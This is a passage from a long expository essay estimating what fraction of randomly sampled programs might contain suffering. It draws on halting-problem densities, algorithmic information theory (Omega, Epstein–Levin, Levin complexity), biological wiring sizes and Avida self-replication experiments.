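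As a warm-up, they found the share of machines whose tables never mention the halt state, and which therefore can't halt. Such a machine has only 4*n* choices for each entry, so the share is

(4*n*)<sup>2*n*</sup> / (4(*n* + 1))<sup>2*n*</sup> = (*n*/(*n* + 1))<sup>2*n*</sup>.

With two states this is 16/81, or about 20 per cent. As *n* grows it falls towards 1/*e*<sup>2</sup>, about 13.5 per cent.

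Their main result covers almost all the machines. When the number of states, *n*, is very large, a random machine will probably enter a new state at each of its early steps, because so many are unused. The rule for a new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so at first the head wanders at random. George Pólya proved that a random walk starting at the end of a one-way tape eventually steps off it with probability 1. Half the machines do so on their first step, and about 92 per cent do so within a hundred steps if *n* is large enough. Running a machine for *n* steps is therefore nearly always enough to find out whether it halts.

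The density of halting machines is 0 if falling off the tape doesn't count as halting and 1 if it does, even though the machines behave the same way.

On this model *f* also tends to 0, provided that nothing suffers in the few steps before the head falls off. That is a poor reason to feel safe, because the result depends entirely on the tape having an end. Turing machines with a two-way tape can compute the same things, but their heads cannot fall off. These machines eventually return to states they have already used, and the random walk then no longer describes them. Hamkins and Miasnikov called this sensitivity to the model unsatisfactory. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, still listed the two-way case as open. The warm-up result also holds for two-way tapes, so a quick check of the table settles at least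 13.5 per cent of cases there.

### Languages full of trivial programs

The share can also change without any change to the hardware. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, start with a universal language whose programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In their new language, program number *x* does the same as the old program *y* if *x* = *y*<sup>2</sup>. If *x* isn't a perfect square, the program outputs 0 and stops. The new language is still universal, because it contains every old program. But only a thousand of the first million numbers are squares, so at least 99.9 per cent of the first million programs halt, and the share that halts approaches 100 per cent further along the list. They also prove that in some universal languages the share of halting programs approaches zero.

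The same construction works for suffering, and it gives two new languages that can each run every program. In the first, the non-square numbers encode programs that print a 0. If printing a 0 is harmless, *f* tends to 0 in this language, whatever it was in the old one. In the second, the non-square numbers encode a program that causes suffering, so *f* tends to 1.

Everyday programming languages contain padding too. Valmari (2013) proves in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* that almost every long string of characters fails to compile as C++. If such strings count as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program does nothing. Among the strings that do compile, almost all the long ones contain comments, which the compiler ignores. Valmari calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that a theorem holds for a reason largely unrelated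 to the question.

When programs are sampled at random, counting strings that don't compile doesn't distort the estimate, as long as *N* and *f* both include them or both exclude them. Suppose a search generates a trillion strings and a thousand of them compile. Its operator can set *N* to a trillion and use a tiny *f*, or set *N* to a thousand and use an *f* that is a billion times larger. The expected number of hazardous programs is the same either way. Combining the thousand with the tiny *f* would make the estimate a billion times too small.

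### The share of halting programs has no limit

A principled way to exclude the contrived language of perfect squares is to require that a language be *optimal*. A language is optimal if it has a program of at most *l* + *c* bits for anything that a program of *l* bits can print in another language, where *c* depends on the other language but not on what is printed. The language of perfect squares is not optimal because *y*<sup>2</sup> has about twice as many digits as *y*, so every useful program becomes about twice as long. Description length is normally defined with an optimal language.

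Bienvenu and colleagues studied what share of programs up to *n* bits long halt in an optimal language. They proved that the share has no limit as *n* grows, because it keeps fluctuating by amounts that don't shrink to zero.

The proof relies on the amount of information in *H*<sub>*n*</sub>, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that halt. Someone who knew *n* and *H*<sub>*n*</sub> could run all these programs side by side until *H*<sub>*n*</sub> of them had halted, and would then know that the rest never will. They could then write down a string that none of the programs had output. That string needs a program of more than *n* bits, but they found it using only *n* and *H*<sub>*n*</sub>. So *H*<sub>*n*</sub> can't have a description much shorter than *n* bits, even for someone who already knows *n*.

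Suppose the share did settle. We can list guesses, one for each *n*, that sweep between 0 and 1 in ever finer steps: 0, 1/2, 1, then 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, and so on. Whatever value the share settled at, and however large we make *d*, the guess would be within 2<sup>−*d*</sup> of the true share for infinitely many *n*. Such a guess supplies roughly the first *d* bits of *H*<sub>*n*</sub>, and we can compute it from *n*. Only about *n* − *d* bits would be left to specify, which is too few once *d* is large, so the share can't settle.

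This theorem is about halting, so it doesn't prove that *f* has no limit. If every program suffers a little, for instance, *f* is 1 at every length. But the theorem does show that a precisely defined property can lack a density in a reasonable programming language, so anyone who talks about the limiting value of *f* has to give a reason to think there is one.

Requiring the language to be optimal does little to fix the share either. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a simple way to change it, which is to put a 0 in front of every program and make every string that begins with 1 run forever. Each program is only one bit longer, so the language is still optimal, but a halting share of 40 per cent becomes 20 per cent. If the strings that begin with 1 halt instead, it becomes 70 per cent. If the strings that begin with 1 are harmless, the same change halves *f*, and making it ten times divides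 *f* by 1,024.

They distinguish qualitative from quantitative questions, which explains most of these results. Whether any method can decide halting for all programs is a qualitative question, and the answer is no in every reasonable language, because translating programs into another language preserves which ones halt. But translation can move programs from a crowded part of the list to a sparse one, so the proportion that halt depends heavily on the language. Whether any program can suffer is likewise a question about programs in general, provided that a translated program suffers whenever the original does, but what share of them suffer is a question about a particular language.

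### Coin tosses give a definite value

A share of infinitely many programs can still have a definite value if short programs count for more than long ones. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, considers a machine that reads its program from coin tosses and decides for itself when to stop reading, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Each halting program *p* of |*p*| bits then comes up with probability 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, and the chance that the machine halts is

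Ω = Σ<sub>*p* halts</sub> 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>.

This probability is a definite number between 0 and 1, even though programs can be any length. No method can compute all its digits, but *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 bits for one machine. If there is a definite fact about which programs suffer, the chance that such a machine runs one of them is also a definite number.

But Chaitin also points out that the value of Ω depends on the programming language. For other properties, the choice of universal machine can even determine whether a program can calculate the probability. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) describes a universal machine that receives an endless stream of random bits and may produce an endless output that some program could also compute. The probability of this is exactly 1/2 on one universal machine and a number that no program can calculate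 on another.

The length of an emulator limits how much the choice of language can change *f*. If machine B can emulate machine A using *c* extra bits, and emulated programs suffer as the originals do, *f* on B is at least *f* on A divided by 2<sup>*c*</sup>. That divisor is about a thousand for a ten-bit emulator and about 10<sup>301</sup> for a thousand-bit one. The larger divisor makes the bound too weak to help in practice, since *N* can't exceed 10<sup>120</sup>.

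Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an example of how large the difference between universal machines can be. If someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results, an ordinary universal machine fed with random bits prints that record with a probability of around 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. A second machine prints the record if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the remaining bits to the ordinary machine. It is also universal, and it prints the record more than half the time. If it instead runs a program that causes suffering whenever the first bit is 0, *f* is at least 1/2.

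Such a machine looks rigged, and Müller tried to make that objection precise by having universal machines emulate one another at random and asking which would come up most often. Rigged machines should be hard to emulate, so they should rarely come up. But over the set of all machines, the process never settles into a stable distribution. Müller argues that any similar attempt will fail, because relabelling the outputs turns one acceptable set of machines into another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine one of the outstanding problems of the field. It treats this choice as equivalent to choosing how to encode programs, because it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. That may be enough to dismiss a machine with suffering built into its first bit, but it provides no rule for choosing among the many sensible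 languages that remain.

### Programs that stop quickly or never

Every real computation also has a run-time limit, *T*. The limit would hardly affect the share if long-running programs almost never did anything new. The title of Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* suggests something like this. Calude and Stay pick a program of a given length at random, and a running time at random from a computable distribution. For any *k*, they can then compute a time after which a program that is still running has a chance of less than 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of ever halting.

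Much of this follows from the assumption about running times. As Calude and Stay say, one cannot choose uniformly among infinitely many times, and any distribution must make very long ones rare. They also support the assumption by arguing that a program's exact halting time has a short description, namely the program plus an instruction to count its steps. Most large numbers have no short description, so possible halting times become ever sparser among large numbers, though some can still be very late.

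Bienvenu and colleagues left out the distribution over times and counted programs equally. They asked how long one must wait until at most a fraction 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of programs are still running but will eventually halt. As *k* increases, the wait grows about as fast as the busy beaver function, so no general method can compute it in advance.

Suffering can come just as late, so a share measured with a limit of *T* steps is only a lower bound on the share with unlimited time, and there is no general way to calculate the gap. This doesn't matter for an operator who stops every program after *T* steps, because the later suffering never happens.

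### Rice's theorem

Finding *f* by testing every program would require a checker that determines whether a given program would suffer. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a large class of such checkers. Valmari states the theorem for properties of the function that a program computes, meaning the relation between its inputs and outputs. If at least one computable function has the property and at least one lacks it, no single method can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Valmari's example is whether a program correctly checks the syntax of C++.

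Rice's theorem applies directly to suffering only if suffering depends on nothing but a program's inputs and outputs, and suffering may depend on more than that. A simulated person answering quiz questions and a long table of the same answers compute the same function, but many people would expect only the first to be able to suffer.

The halting problem leads to much the same conclusion without that condition. The 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false can be changed to start a suffering program instead of halting. If the search itself is painless, the new program suffers only if the conjecture is false, so determining whether it suffers would settle the conjecture. A checker that worked on every program could determine in the same way whether any painless program halts.

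A checker can still be right about a great many programs. Valmari discusses testers for halting that may answer "I don't know" but are never wrong. Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate is cautious in the same way. Every such halting tester fails to decide infinitely many programs, but for any given program some tester gives the right answer, because one more correct answer can always be added to a tester's list. The theorem also does not rule out a value for *f*, because whether a given program halts is a definite fact even when no general method can determine it.

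The obstacle disappears if there is a time limit. Chaitin notes that anyone can find out what a program does in the first trillion years by waiting and watching. The theorem does not rule out running a program for *T* steps, recording everything that happens and applying a test to the record.

### What a claim about *f* has to specify

Suppose that people agree on a language, a maximum length of *L* bits, a limit of *T* steps and a test for suffering that gives a verdict on any finite record of a run. If every program is equally likely,

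*f* = (programs of up to *L* bits that suffer within *T* steps) / (all programs of up to *L* bits).

Both numbers are finite, so in principle they can be counted. If some programs are likelier than others, *f* is the total probability of the programs that suffer. Lloyd's 10<sup>31</sup> operations would be enough to run every 60-bit program for a million steps, but not every 100-bit program. For longer programs, an investigator would have to sample. If *M* independent draws include no program that suffers, *f* is below about 3/*M* with 95 per cent confidence.

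Computer science can supply every part of the fraction's definition except the test for suffering. Two people who use different tests are estimating different fractions, even if they agree on everything else, and more computing won't reconcile their answers.

Claims such as "almost no possible programs suffer", "most algorithms are harmless" or "one algorithm in 10<sup>15</sup> suffers" are neither true nor false until someone specifies how the programs are drawn and how long they run. A few claims do hold in every universal language. If no computation can suffer, *f* is zero in all of them. If some program can suffer and emulated suffering counts, a program chosen by coin tosses has a positive chance of suffering in all of them.

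Anyone who builds a system to run randomly sampled programs has chosen a language, a sampling distribution and a time limit, perhaps without thinking of them in those terms. Those choices define *f* as precisely as the test for suffering allows. A value of *f* measured in one search is evidence about another only to the extent that the two searches sample similar programs and run them for similar times.

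## Estimates from the length of the shortest program that suffers

One commenter estimated *f* without counting any programs, telling Deutsch's readers that the share of suffering programs is roughly 2<sup>−complexity</sup>, where the complexity is that of the idea "minds in horrible agony". A complexity of 30 bits would make the share about one in a billion, and 500 bits would make it about one in 10<sup>151</sup>. The commenter thought that even 500 bits would be too few for a program that detects such minds.

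If *f* were 10<sup>−151</sup>, no computer within the physical limits on *N* would be likely to run a hazardous program by chance. But the 500 bits are a guess at the length of a program that detects minds in agony, whereas a hazardous program only has to contain such a mind.

The shortest program that suffers is at most slightly longer than the shortest program that detects suffering, and it could be far shorter. Suppose a detector reads the record of a program's run and reports whether the run contained agony. Adding a loop turns the detector into a program that suffers. The loop runs all programs of up to 10 bits for 10 steps, then all programs of up to 11 bits for 11 steps, and so on, until the detector finds agony in one of the records. If any program suffers, this one eventually will too, and the loop adds only a fixed number of bits to the detector. The shortest program that suffers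 could be far shorter than the detector because a program can contain pain without containing anything that recognizes pain. Evolution, for example, produced animals that feel pain without starting from a definition of it.

The complexity of the idea is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest hazardous program, which makes 2<sup>−complexity</sup> a rough *lower* limit on the share. The commenter used this limit as an estimate of the share itself. To justify that, one must also show that the shortest hazardous program isn't much shorter than the detector and that longer hazardous programs don't add much to the total.

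### A share that does not shrink as programs lengthen

Let *k* be the length in bits of the shortest hazardous program that is *self-delimiting*, which means that the machine can tell where the program ends. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a simple way to do this for any program, by doubling every bit and then adding 01 at the end. For example, 101 becomes 11 00 11 01. A machine that reads two bits at a time will get only 00 or 11 until it reaches the 01 that marks the end. It can then run the program without reading the bits that follow.

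Now take all strings of *n* bits, where *n* is at least *k*. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them, and 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> begin with the *k* bits of the hazardous program. The machine runs the same suffering mind for each of these, whatever comes afterwards. The hazardous share is therefore at least

2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> / 2<sup>*n*</sup> = 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

The length *n* cancels out. If *k* were 20, about one in a million 20-bit strings would be hazardous. The share of hazardous 1,000-bit strings would be at least as large, because the last 980 bits could be anything. Similarly, adding digits to the end of every telephone number doesn't change the share that begin with a given area code.

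A larger memory would thus not make Deutsch's computer safer. If the machine starts reading at the beginning of its memory and ignores whatever follows the end of a program, the number of contents that would cause suffering grows just as fast as the total number of possible contents. Their share does not shrink, even in a terabyte of memory, which has 2<sup>8,000,000,000,000</sup> possible contents.

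The bound depends on the machine ignoring the unused bits. This happens automatically when programs are drawn by coin tosses, because the machine stops reading once it has a complete program. But if a language rejects a whole string because of an error near the end, the share could keep shrinking as strings get longer. Requiring the language to be optimal isn't enough to prevent this. Bienvenu and colleagues note that an optimal language may have no halting programs of even length, so what holds for strings of one length can fail for the next.

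Each hazardous program adds to the share. If none of them is the beginning of another, a 20-bit program and two 21-bit programs contribute 2<sup>−20</sup> + 2<sup>−21</sup> + 2<sup>−21</sup>, twice as much as the 20-bit program alone. The total could in principle be far larger than the contribution of the shortest program. Suppose that the shortest hazardous program has 500 bits, and that 2<sup>700</sup> of the 2<sup>1,000</sup> strings of 1,000 bits are also hazardous programs. Together these longer programs contribute 2<sup>700</sup> × 2<sup>−1,000</sup> = 2<sup>−300</sup>, so an estimate based only on the shortest program would be too low by a factor of about 2<sup>200</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>60</sup>.

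### Sets have simple members

A theorem by Samuel Epstein and Leonid Levin largely rules this out. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin 2011) addresses a puzzle in reasoning from evidence. The usual advice is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, which has the highest probability of any single explanation under the weights 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. But its probability might be negligible next to the combined probability of all the complicated explanations that also fit. Similarly, the probability of the shortest hazardous program might be negligible next to the combined probability of all the longer ones.

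Let *D* be a finite set of strings. Let **M**(*D*) be the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses prints some member of *D*, and let *K*(*x*) be the description length of *x*, measured with self-delimiting programs. Epstein and Levin proved that, apart from terms that grow only logarithmically,

the smallest *K*(*x*) in *D* ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/**M**(*D*)) + **I**(*D* : *H*).

Here *H* is the halting sequence, the endless string of bits recording which programs halt, and **I**(*D* : *H*) is the number of bits by which access to *H* would shorten the description of *D*. This number is small for most sets. If the members of such a set have a total probability of 2<sup>−300</sup>, at least one of them has a description of about 300 bits. Such a set can't reach that total with 1,000-bit members if its simplest member needs a 500-bit description.

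The exceptions are peculiar. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) gives the example of the set of all *n*-bit strings that have no description much shorter than *n* bits. None of these strings is simple, and each has a probability of only about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, but they make up most *n*-bit strings, so the set as a whole has a high probability. Specifying exactly which strings belong to it requires knowing which shorter programs halt and what they print. *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (Levin, 2014), a later version of Epstein and Levin's paper that credits the central idea to Epstein, holds that no process, natural or artificial, can generate sets with much information about the halting sequence, which records which programs halt.

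The proof turns on a short list of strings that hits nearly every probable set. Epstein (2022), in *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints*, gives a version that is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose that a set has a probability of one in a million under some distribution, and that someone draws 20 million strings from that distribution. The chance that none of them is in the set is

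(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>20,000,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−20</sup>,

or about two in a billion. This is true of every set with that probability. So for any collection of such sets, some list of 20 million strings must miss at most about two in a billion of them. A program can search for the first list that does this, and 25 bits are then enough to say which entry on the list is meant. That is close to the 20 bits that correspond to a probability of one in a million. Doubling the list costs one more bit and cuts the missed share to *e*<sup>−40</sup>, so it is cheap to make the list long enough to hit every set that isn't a freak in its collection. Sets that are freaks in every simply described collection turn out to be the ones with a lot of halting information.

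For a total probability above 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, Muchnik and colleagues bound the description length of the simplest member by

*k* + *K*(*k*) + log *K*(*k*) + *α* + O(log *β*) + O(1),

where *α* is the length of the description of the collection and *β* measures how unusual the set is within it. The O terms stand for quantities that are at most a constant multiple of what is in the brackets. With *k* at 300, the second and third terms add roughly 20 bits. Many complicated members could therefore outweigh the simplest by a factor of a million or so, and by more if the constant is large. They couldn't do so by 2<sup>200</sup> unless the remaining terms were that large too.

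### Applying the theorem to suffering

Epstein and Levin's theorem is about what programs print, but suffering depends on what happens while they run, so applying the theorem to suffering requires a further inference.

With a run-time limit of *T* steps, each program has a record of the bits it read and everything that happened in its first *T* steps. Only finitely many records are possible, and a program could calculate the probability that coin tosses give to each. The records that contain suffering form a set *D*, whose total probability is exactly *f*. Unless *D* is one of the exceptions, it has a member whose description is about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) bits long, plus the few bits needed to specify *T*. Since the record includes the original program, a short addition to the description can extract that program and run it. The result is a hazardous program of about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*)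 bits, provided that emulated suffering counts.

So a high value of *f* requires a short hazardous program. Let *k*<sub>*T*</sub> be the length of the shortest program that suffers within *T* steps, and *k*<sub>∞</sub> the length of the shortest that suffers at all, however long that takes. Ignoring the smaller terms,

2<sup>−*k*<sub>*T*</sub></sup> ≤ *f* ≤ 2<sup>−*k*<sub>∞</sub></sup>.

The left side is the bound from self-delimiting programs, and the right side comes from the theorem.

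The set of suffering records is unlikely to be an exception. If a program can test a record for suffering, then the test and the value of *T* are enough to compute *D*. For such cases, Epstein relies on a conservation law under which a computation can't add more halting information than the length of the program that performs it. A 1,000-bit test can therefore add at most about 1,000 bits of halting information, and only if the test has something to do with halting. That might be true of a test that counted pain only in programs that would eventually stop, but ordinary theories of pain don't include that condition. If the only correct test were an enormous list of cases with no pattern, however, the theorem would give no useful limit.

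The more serious weakness is the difference between *k*<sub>*T*</sub> and *k*<sub>∞</sub>. The short program the theorem provides may take far longer than *T* steps, since it may have to search through a huge number of candidates before it runs anything that suffers. Epstein and Levin warn in a footnote that time-limited versions of such results are often not straightforward, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

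Epstein's later paper has a time-limited version. It starts with a random string of *n* bits, a fast process that turns it into another string of *n* bits, and a property that a fast program can check. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If a share *δ* of the random strings leads to results with the property, then a program can quickly produce some string with the property from a description of at most about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*) + O(log *n*) bits. The proof assumes the existence of a certain kind of pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that passes for random. Cryptographers often make such assumptions, though nobody has proved them.

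In one of Epstein's examples, each column of an *n*-by-*n* grid of 0s and 1s must be given a plus or minus sign so that every row's sum lies between −4√(*n* ln *n*) and 4√(*n* ln *n*). Random signs usually work. The theorem implies that if a fast program can generate the grids, some working choice of signs has a description of only O(log *n*) bits, even though most choices need about *n* bits.

The same reasoning would apply to suffering if a fast program could run the samples, write out their records and test them. A hazardous share of *δ* would then imply a hazardous program of about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*) bits that also runs reasonably fast. This would narrow the gap between the two limits on *f* but not close it, because the result describes behavior as *n* grows without end, and a fixed power of *n* can be a very large number of steps. Epstein leaves exponential run times to future work.

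### How long might the shortest one be?

Nobody has found the shortest hazardous program, but describing any program that would suffer puts an upper limit on its length. The most direct candidate is a stored human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and on the order of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between them. A list of the synapses could use 37 bits to identify each of the two connected neurons and 8 bits for the strength of the connection. At 82 bits per synapse, the list comes to about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

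This leaves out the rules by which neurons change their activity, the chemicals that alter many synapses at once, and any body or surroundings. Each would add to the length, though probably not by much compared with the list. The list also includes many bits that don't matter for the share. If a brain in agony would still be in agony whatever the last four bits of every synapse's strength were, coin tosses could set those bits, and 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> fewer bits would have to be right. The probability of producing *some* suffering brain depends only on the bits that have to be right. Nobody knows how many there are, but exact copies of a particular person must be a tiny fraction of the suffering brains that coin tosses could produce.

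The genome gives a much lower figure. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. That is more than a million times shorter than the list of synapses, so most of the brain's wiring can't be written out in the genome and must come from growth and experience. A program based on the genome would also need the chemistry of a cell, a fertilized egg with its proteins in place, a substitute for a womb, and surroundings in which to learn. The laws of chemistry may be short, but nobody has a short description of the egg. Simulating the molecules of a growing body would also take far more steps than running the finished brain.

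The list of synapses is shorter for smaller animals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 chemical synapses. Identifying a neuron takes 9 bits, so an entry with two neurons and an 8-bit strength takes 26 bits, and the whole list takes about 180,000 bits. An adult fruit fly's brain has around 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. At 44 bits per synapse, the list takes about 2.2 billion bits, though combining the synapses that join the same two neurons would make it several times shorter.

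The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits, which is about a thousand times as long as its wiring list. The fly's genome is under 400 million bits, which is much shorter than its wiring list. Storing a worm's nervous system therefore takes fewer bits than storing the instructions for growing it, while the reverse is true for a fly or a person.

Wiring diagrams show which neurons are connected, but they give only a rough idea of how strong each connection is or how a neuron responds to its inputs, and a simulation needs both. A simulated worm might also need a simulated body to have anything to respond to. Even a perfect simulation would count as a program that suffers only if worms or flies can suffer, which depends on how simple something can be and still suffer.

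The last route starts from laws instead of animals. A program could specify some simple physics, run it for a very long time and let life evolve. These laws can be short. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Live and dead cells each have nine possible counts of live neighbours, so 18 bits specify the whole rule. The rest of the program has to store the grid, apply the rule and set up a starting pattern, which can come from leftover coin tosses. Nobody has seen a creature that could suffer evolve in the Game of Life. The game can run any program, but that doesn't show that suffering will arise from a random start in any reasonable time.

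Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one big computer, and argues that this may take much less information than computing ours alone. A program that counts upwards for ever is shorter than most of the numbers it prints. Similarly, a program that runs all programs can be shorter than most of the programs it runs. It takes turns among them, which is called dovetailing, so that each step of each universe is eventually computed. The Great Programmer doesn't worry about time, and the creatures inside a universe can't tell how many instructions the computer spends on other universes between two of their own moments.

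If any program can suffer, Schmidhuber's program is hazardous. It needs only an emulator for its own language and a schedule, which might take only a few hundred bits in a very compact language. It doesn't need to contain the location of the suffering, because the suffering occurs whether or not anyone locates it. Printing out one particular sufferer would require an address, which could be longer than the rest of the program.

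| Route | Rough length in bits | 2<sup>−length</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Running every program in turn | a few hundred | 10<sup>−90</sup> at 300 bits |
| Worm wiring list | 180,000 | 10<sup>−55,000</sup> |
| Fly wiring list | 2.2 billion | 10<sup>−660,000,000</sup> |
| Human genome | 6 billion | 10<sup>−1,900,000,000</sup> |
| Human synapse list | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>−2,500,000,000,000,000</sup> |

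All five are upper limits on the length, so someone could still find a shorter program. Chaitin proved that a given set of axioms can't be used to prove that any particular string has a description length above a certain constant. A large lower limit on *k*<sub>∞</sub> may be just as hard to prove. A time limit makes lower limits provable, since anyone with a test for suffering could check whether *k*<sub>*T*</sub> is above 40 by running all programs of up to 40 bits for a million steps.

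The wiring lists and the genome are far too long for random sampling to find as they stand. Even for the worm, a sample of 10<sup>31</sup> programs would probably include one only if no more than about 100 of the 180,000 bits had to be right and the rest could take any value. A system that needs so few correct bits would have little in common with a worm. If random sampling ever finds a program that suffers, it will be either much simpler than a connection-by-connection copy of an animal's nervous system or something that grows from a short description.

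The physical limit of 10<sup>120</sup> programs assumes that each program runs for a single step. On that assumption, running every program in turn seems to show that the commenter was wrong to dismiss 500 bits, and the share at 300 bits, 10<sup>−90</sup>, is within the limit.

### Paying for short programs with time

If *f*(*T*) is the share of programs that suffer within *T* steps, the expected number of hazardous programs in a budget of *C* steps is

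(*C*/*T*) × *f*(*T*).

Consider one hazardous program of *k* bits that starts to suffer after *t* steps. The limit *T* has to be at least *t* for it to matter. With *T* set to exactly *t*, the program comes up an average of *C* × 2<sup>−*k*</sup>/*t* times, which is at least 1 if

*k* + log<sub>2</sub> *t* ≤ log<sub>2</sub> *C*.

Each doubling of the run time therefore counts as much as one extra bit of length. Computer scientists call the sum of the length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of the run time Levin complexity. With Lloyd's figures, this sum can be at most 103 bits for the operations performed by all computers up to about 2001, 133 bits for a billion times as many operations, and 399 bits for the whole observable universe.

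Measured this way, Schmidhuber's program loses its advantage. Suppose that the simplest direct sufferer has *k* bits and takes *t* steps. A program that takes turns among all programs must divide its time between them, and a good schedule gives each *k*-bit program a share of about 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The sufferer then has to wait until about 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *t* steps have passed. If the scheduling program is 300 bits long, its own sum is

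300 + log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>*k*</sup> × *t*) = 300 + *k* + log<sub>2</sub> *t*,

which is 300 bits worse than drawing the sufferer directly. The program is short only because it postpones the search that random sampling would otherwise do. The loop built around a detector has the same problem.

A program that simulates physical laws might do better, because evolution isn't a blind search through programs, but its run time is limited. If the sum is 133 bits and the program takes 100, 33 bits remain for run time, or about 8.6 billion steps. On a Game of Life grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, updating every cell takes about a million steps even if each cell needs only one. The program could therefore run for at most 8,192 generations, which seems far too few for a random pattern to evolve into a creature that suffers. A computer at the 399-bit limit would have 299 bits left for run time, so a lack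 of time would no longer rule out such a creature.

A replay of the actual universe's history would not fit even there. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) argues that a computer simulating the universe would need to be as large as the universe and use as much energy. It also leaves open whether a program for the universe exists. Simulating one pond or planet would need far less, but the program would have to describe that pond or planet, which may take more bits than the laws of physics.

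The sum depends on the choice of machine. *Improving the Space-Bounded Version of Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem via "Naive" Derandomization* (2010) describes a universal machine that can imitate any other with a constant number of extra bits and a run time of at most *ct* log *t* instead of *t*, where *c* is a constant. For a run of 2<sup>40</sup> steps, the logarithm multiplies the time by 40, which adds only about 5 bits to the sum. The constants matter more, because an emulator of 100 bits would use nearly the whole allowance of 103 bits. A claim that hazards are within reach on one machine may therefore be false on another.

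The commenter on *Computation Hazards* who guessed that accidental hazards run for a long time relative to their size also doubted that running most algorithms would simulate anything sentient for long enough to matter. The two opinions are consistent if short hazardous programs are slow and fast ones are long, so that every hazard has a large sum. Whether this pattern holds is an empirical question about small programs, and a single short, fast program that suffers would disprove it.

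The guess also affects how an operator should choose the limit *T*. Suppose only two programs are hazardous. One is 80 bits long and starts to suffer within 2<sup>10</sup> steps, or about a thousand. The other is 60 bits long and takes almost 2<sup>40</sup> steps, or about a trillion, to start suffering. The budget is 2<sup>103</sup> steps.

| Limit (*T*) | Programs run | *f*(*T*) | Expected hazardous programs |
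|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>10</sup> | 2<sup>93</sup> | 2<sup>−80</sup> | 8,192 |
| 2<sup>40</sup> | 2<sup>63</sup> | about 2<sup>−60</sup> | about 8 |

The longer limit makes *f* a million times larger but reduces the number of hazardous programs by a factor of a thousand. An operator who measured only *f* would prefer the short limit, even though it allows more hazardous programs.

Counting programs doesn't account for how long each one suffers. If both limits are doubled, each hazardous program suffers for at least half its run. Suppose each step of suffering counts as one unit. With the short limit, the computation runs about 4,096 hazardous programs that suffer for 2<sup>10</sup> steps each, about 4 million units in total. With the long limit, it runs about four that suffer for 2<sup>40</sup> steps each, about 4 trillion units in total. By this measure, the short limit is better, with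 about a millionth of the suffering.

In general, a *k*-bit program that suffers for half of its *T* steps contributes

(*C*/*T*) × 2<sup>−*k*</sup> × *T*/2 = *C* × 2<sup>−*k*</sup>/2

units on average, and *T* cancels out. Run time makes it less likely that a computation includes a slow sufferer, but the sufferer then suffers for longer to the same degree. The slow, short programs in the commenter's guess may thus be unlikely to turn up at all and still account for most of the expected suffering, if the limit is long enough to reach the point where they begin to suffer.

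## What turns up when small programs are run at random or exhaustively

Researchers could test the commenter's guess that accidental hazards are slow for their size if they knew how to recognize suffering in the record of a program's run. Computers can already run every short program in some languages, and people have run hundreds of trillions of random programs in others. The closest evidence is about self-replication rather than suffering.

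A self-replicating program makes a working copy of itself. This property is rare and depends on what the program does when it runs, but researchers can test for it by running the program and looking for the copy. Self-replication and suffering don't imply each other, so none of the shares below estimates *f*. They do show how the share of programs with a rare property changes with program length, sampling method and programming language.

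### Every eight-instruction program in Avida

Avida is software for studying evolution, first developed in 1993. It runs a population of small programs, each a string of instructions that a simulated processor carries out in order. There are 26 possible instructions, labeled a to z, so a program can be written as a string of letters. Most instructions do something simple, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the program. Three are essential for copying: w sets aside memory for an offspring, v copies a single instruction into it, and x splits it off as a separate program. Because v copies only one instruction at a time, a program that copies itself, called a replicator, has to repeat v in a loop before using x.

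Avida's designers wrote the first ancestor by hand because they assumed that self-replicating programs were too rare to find by chance (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015, *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*). One standard ancestor has 15 instructions. In *From Entropy to Information*, Adami and LaBar (2015) calculated that if it were the only replicator of its length, a thousand processors, each testing a million random programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it. They then tested a billion random 15-instruction programs and found 58 different replicators.

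Replicators were therefore about 10<sup>14</sup> times as common as one would have estimated from the one known example. An estimate of *f* based on the wiring of a human brain could also be too low, because it counts only one way of suffering. We can't infer the size of that error from the Avida result.

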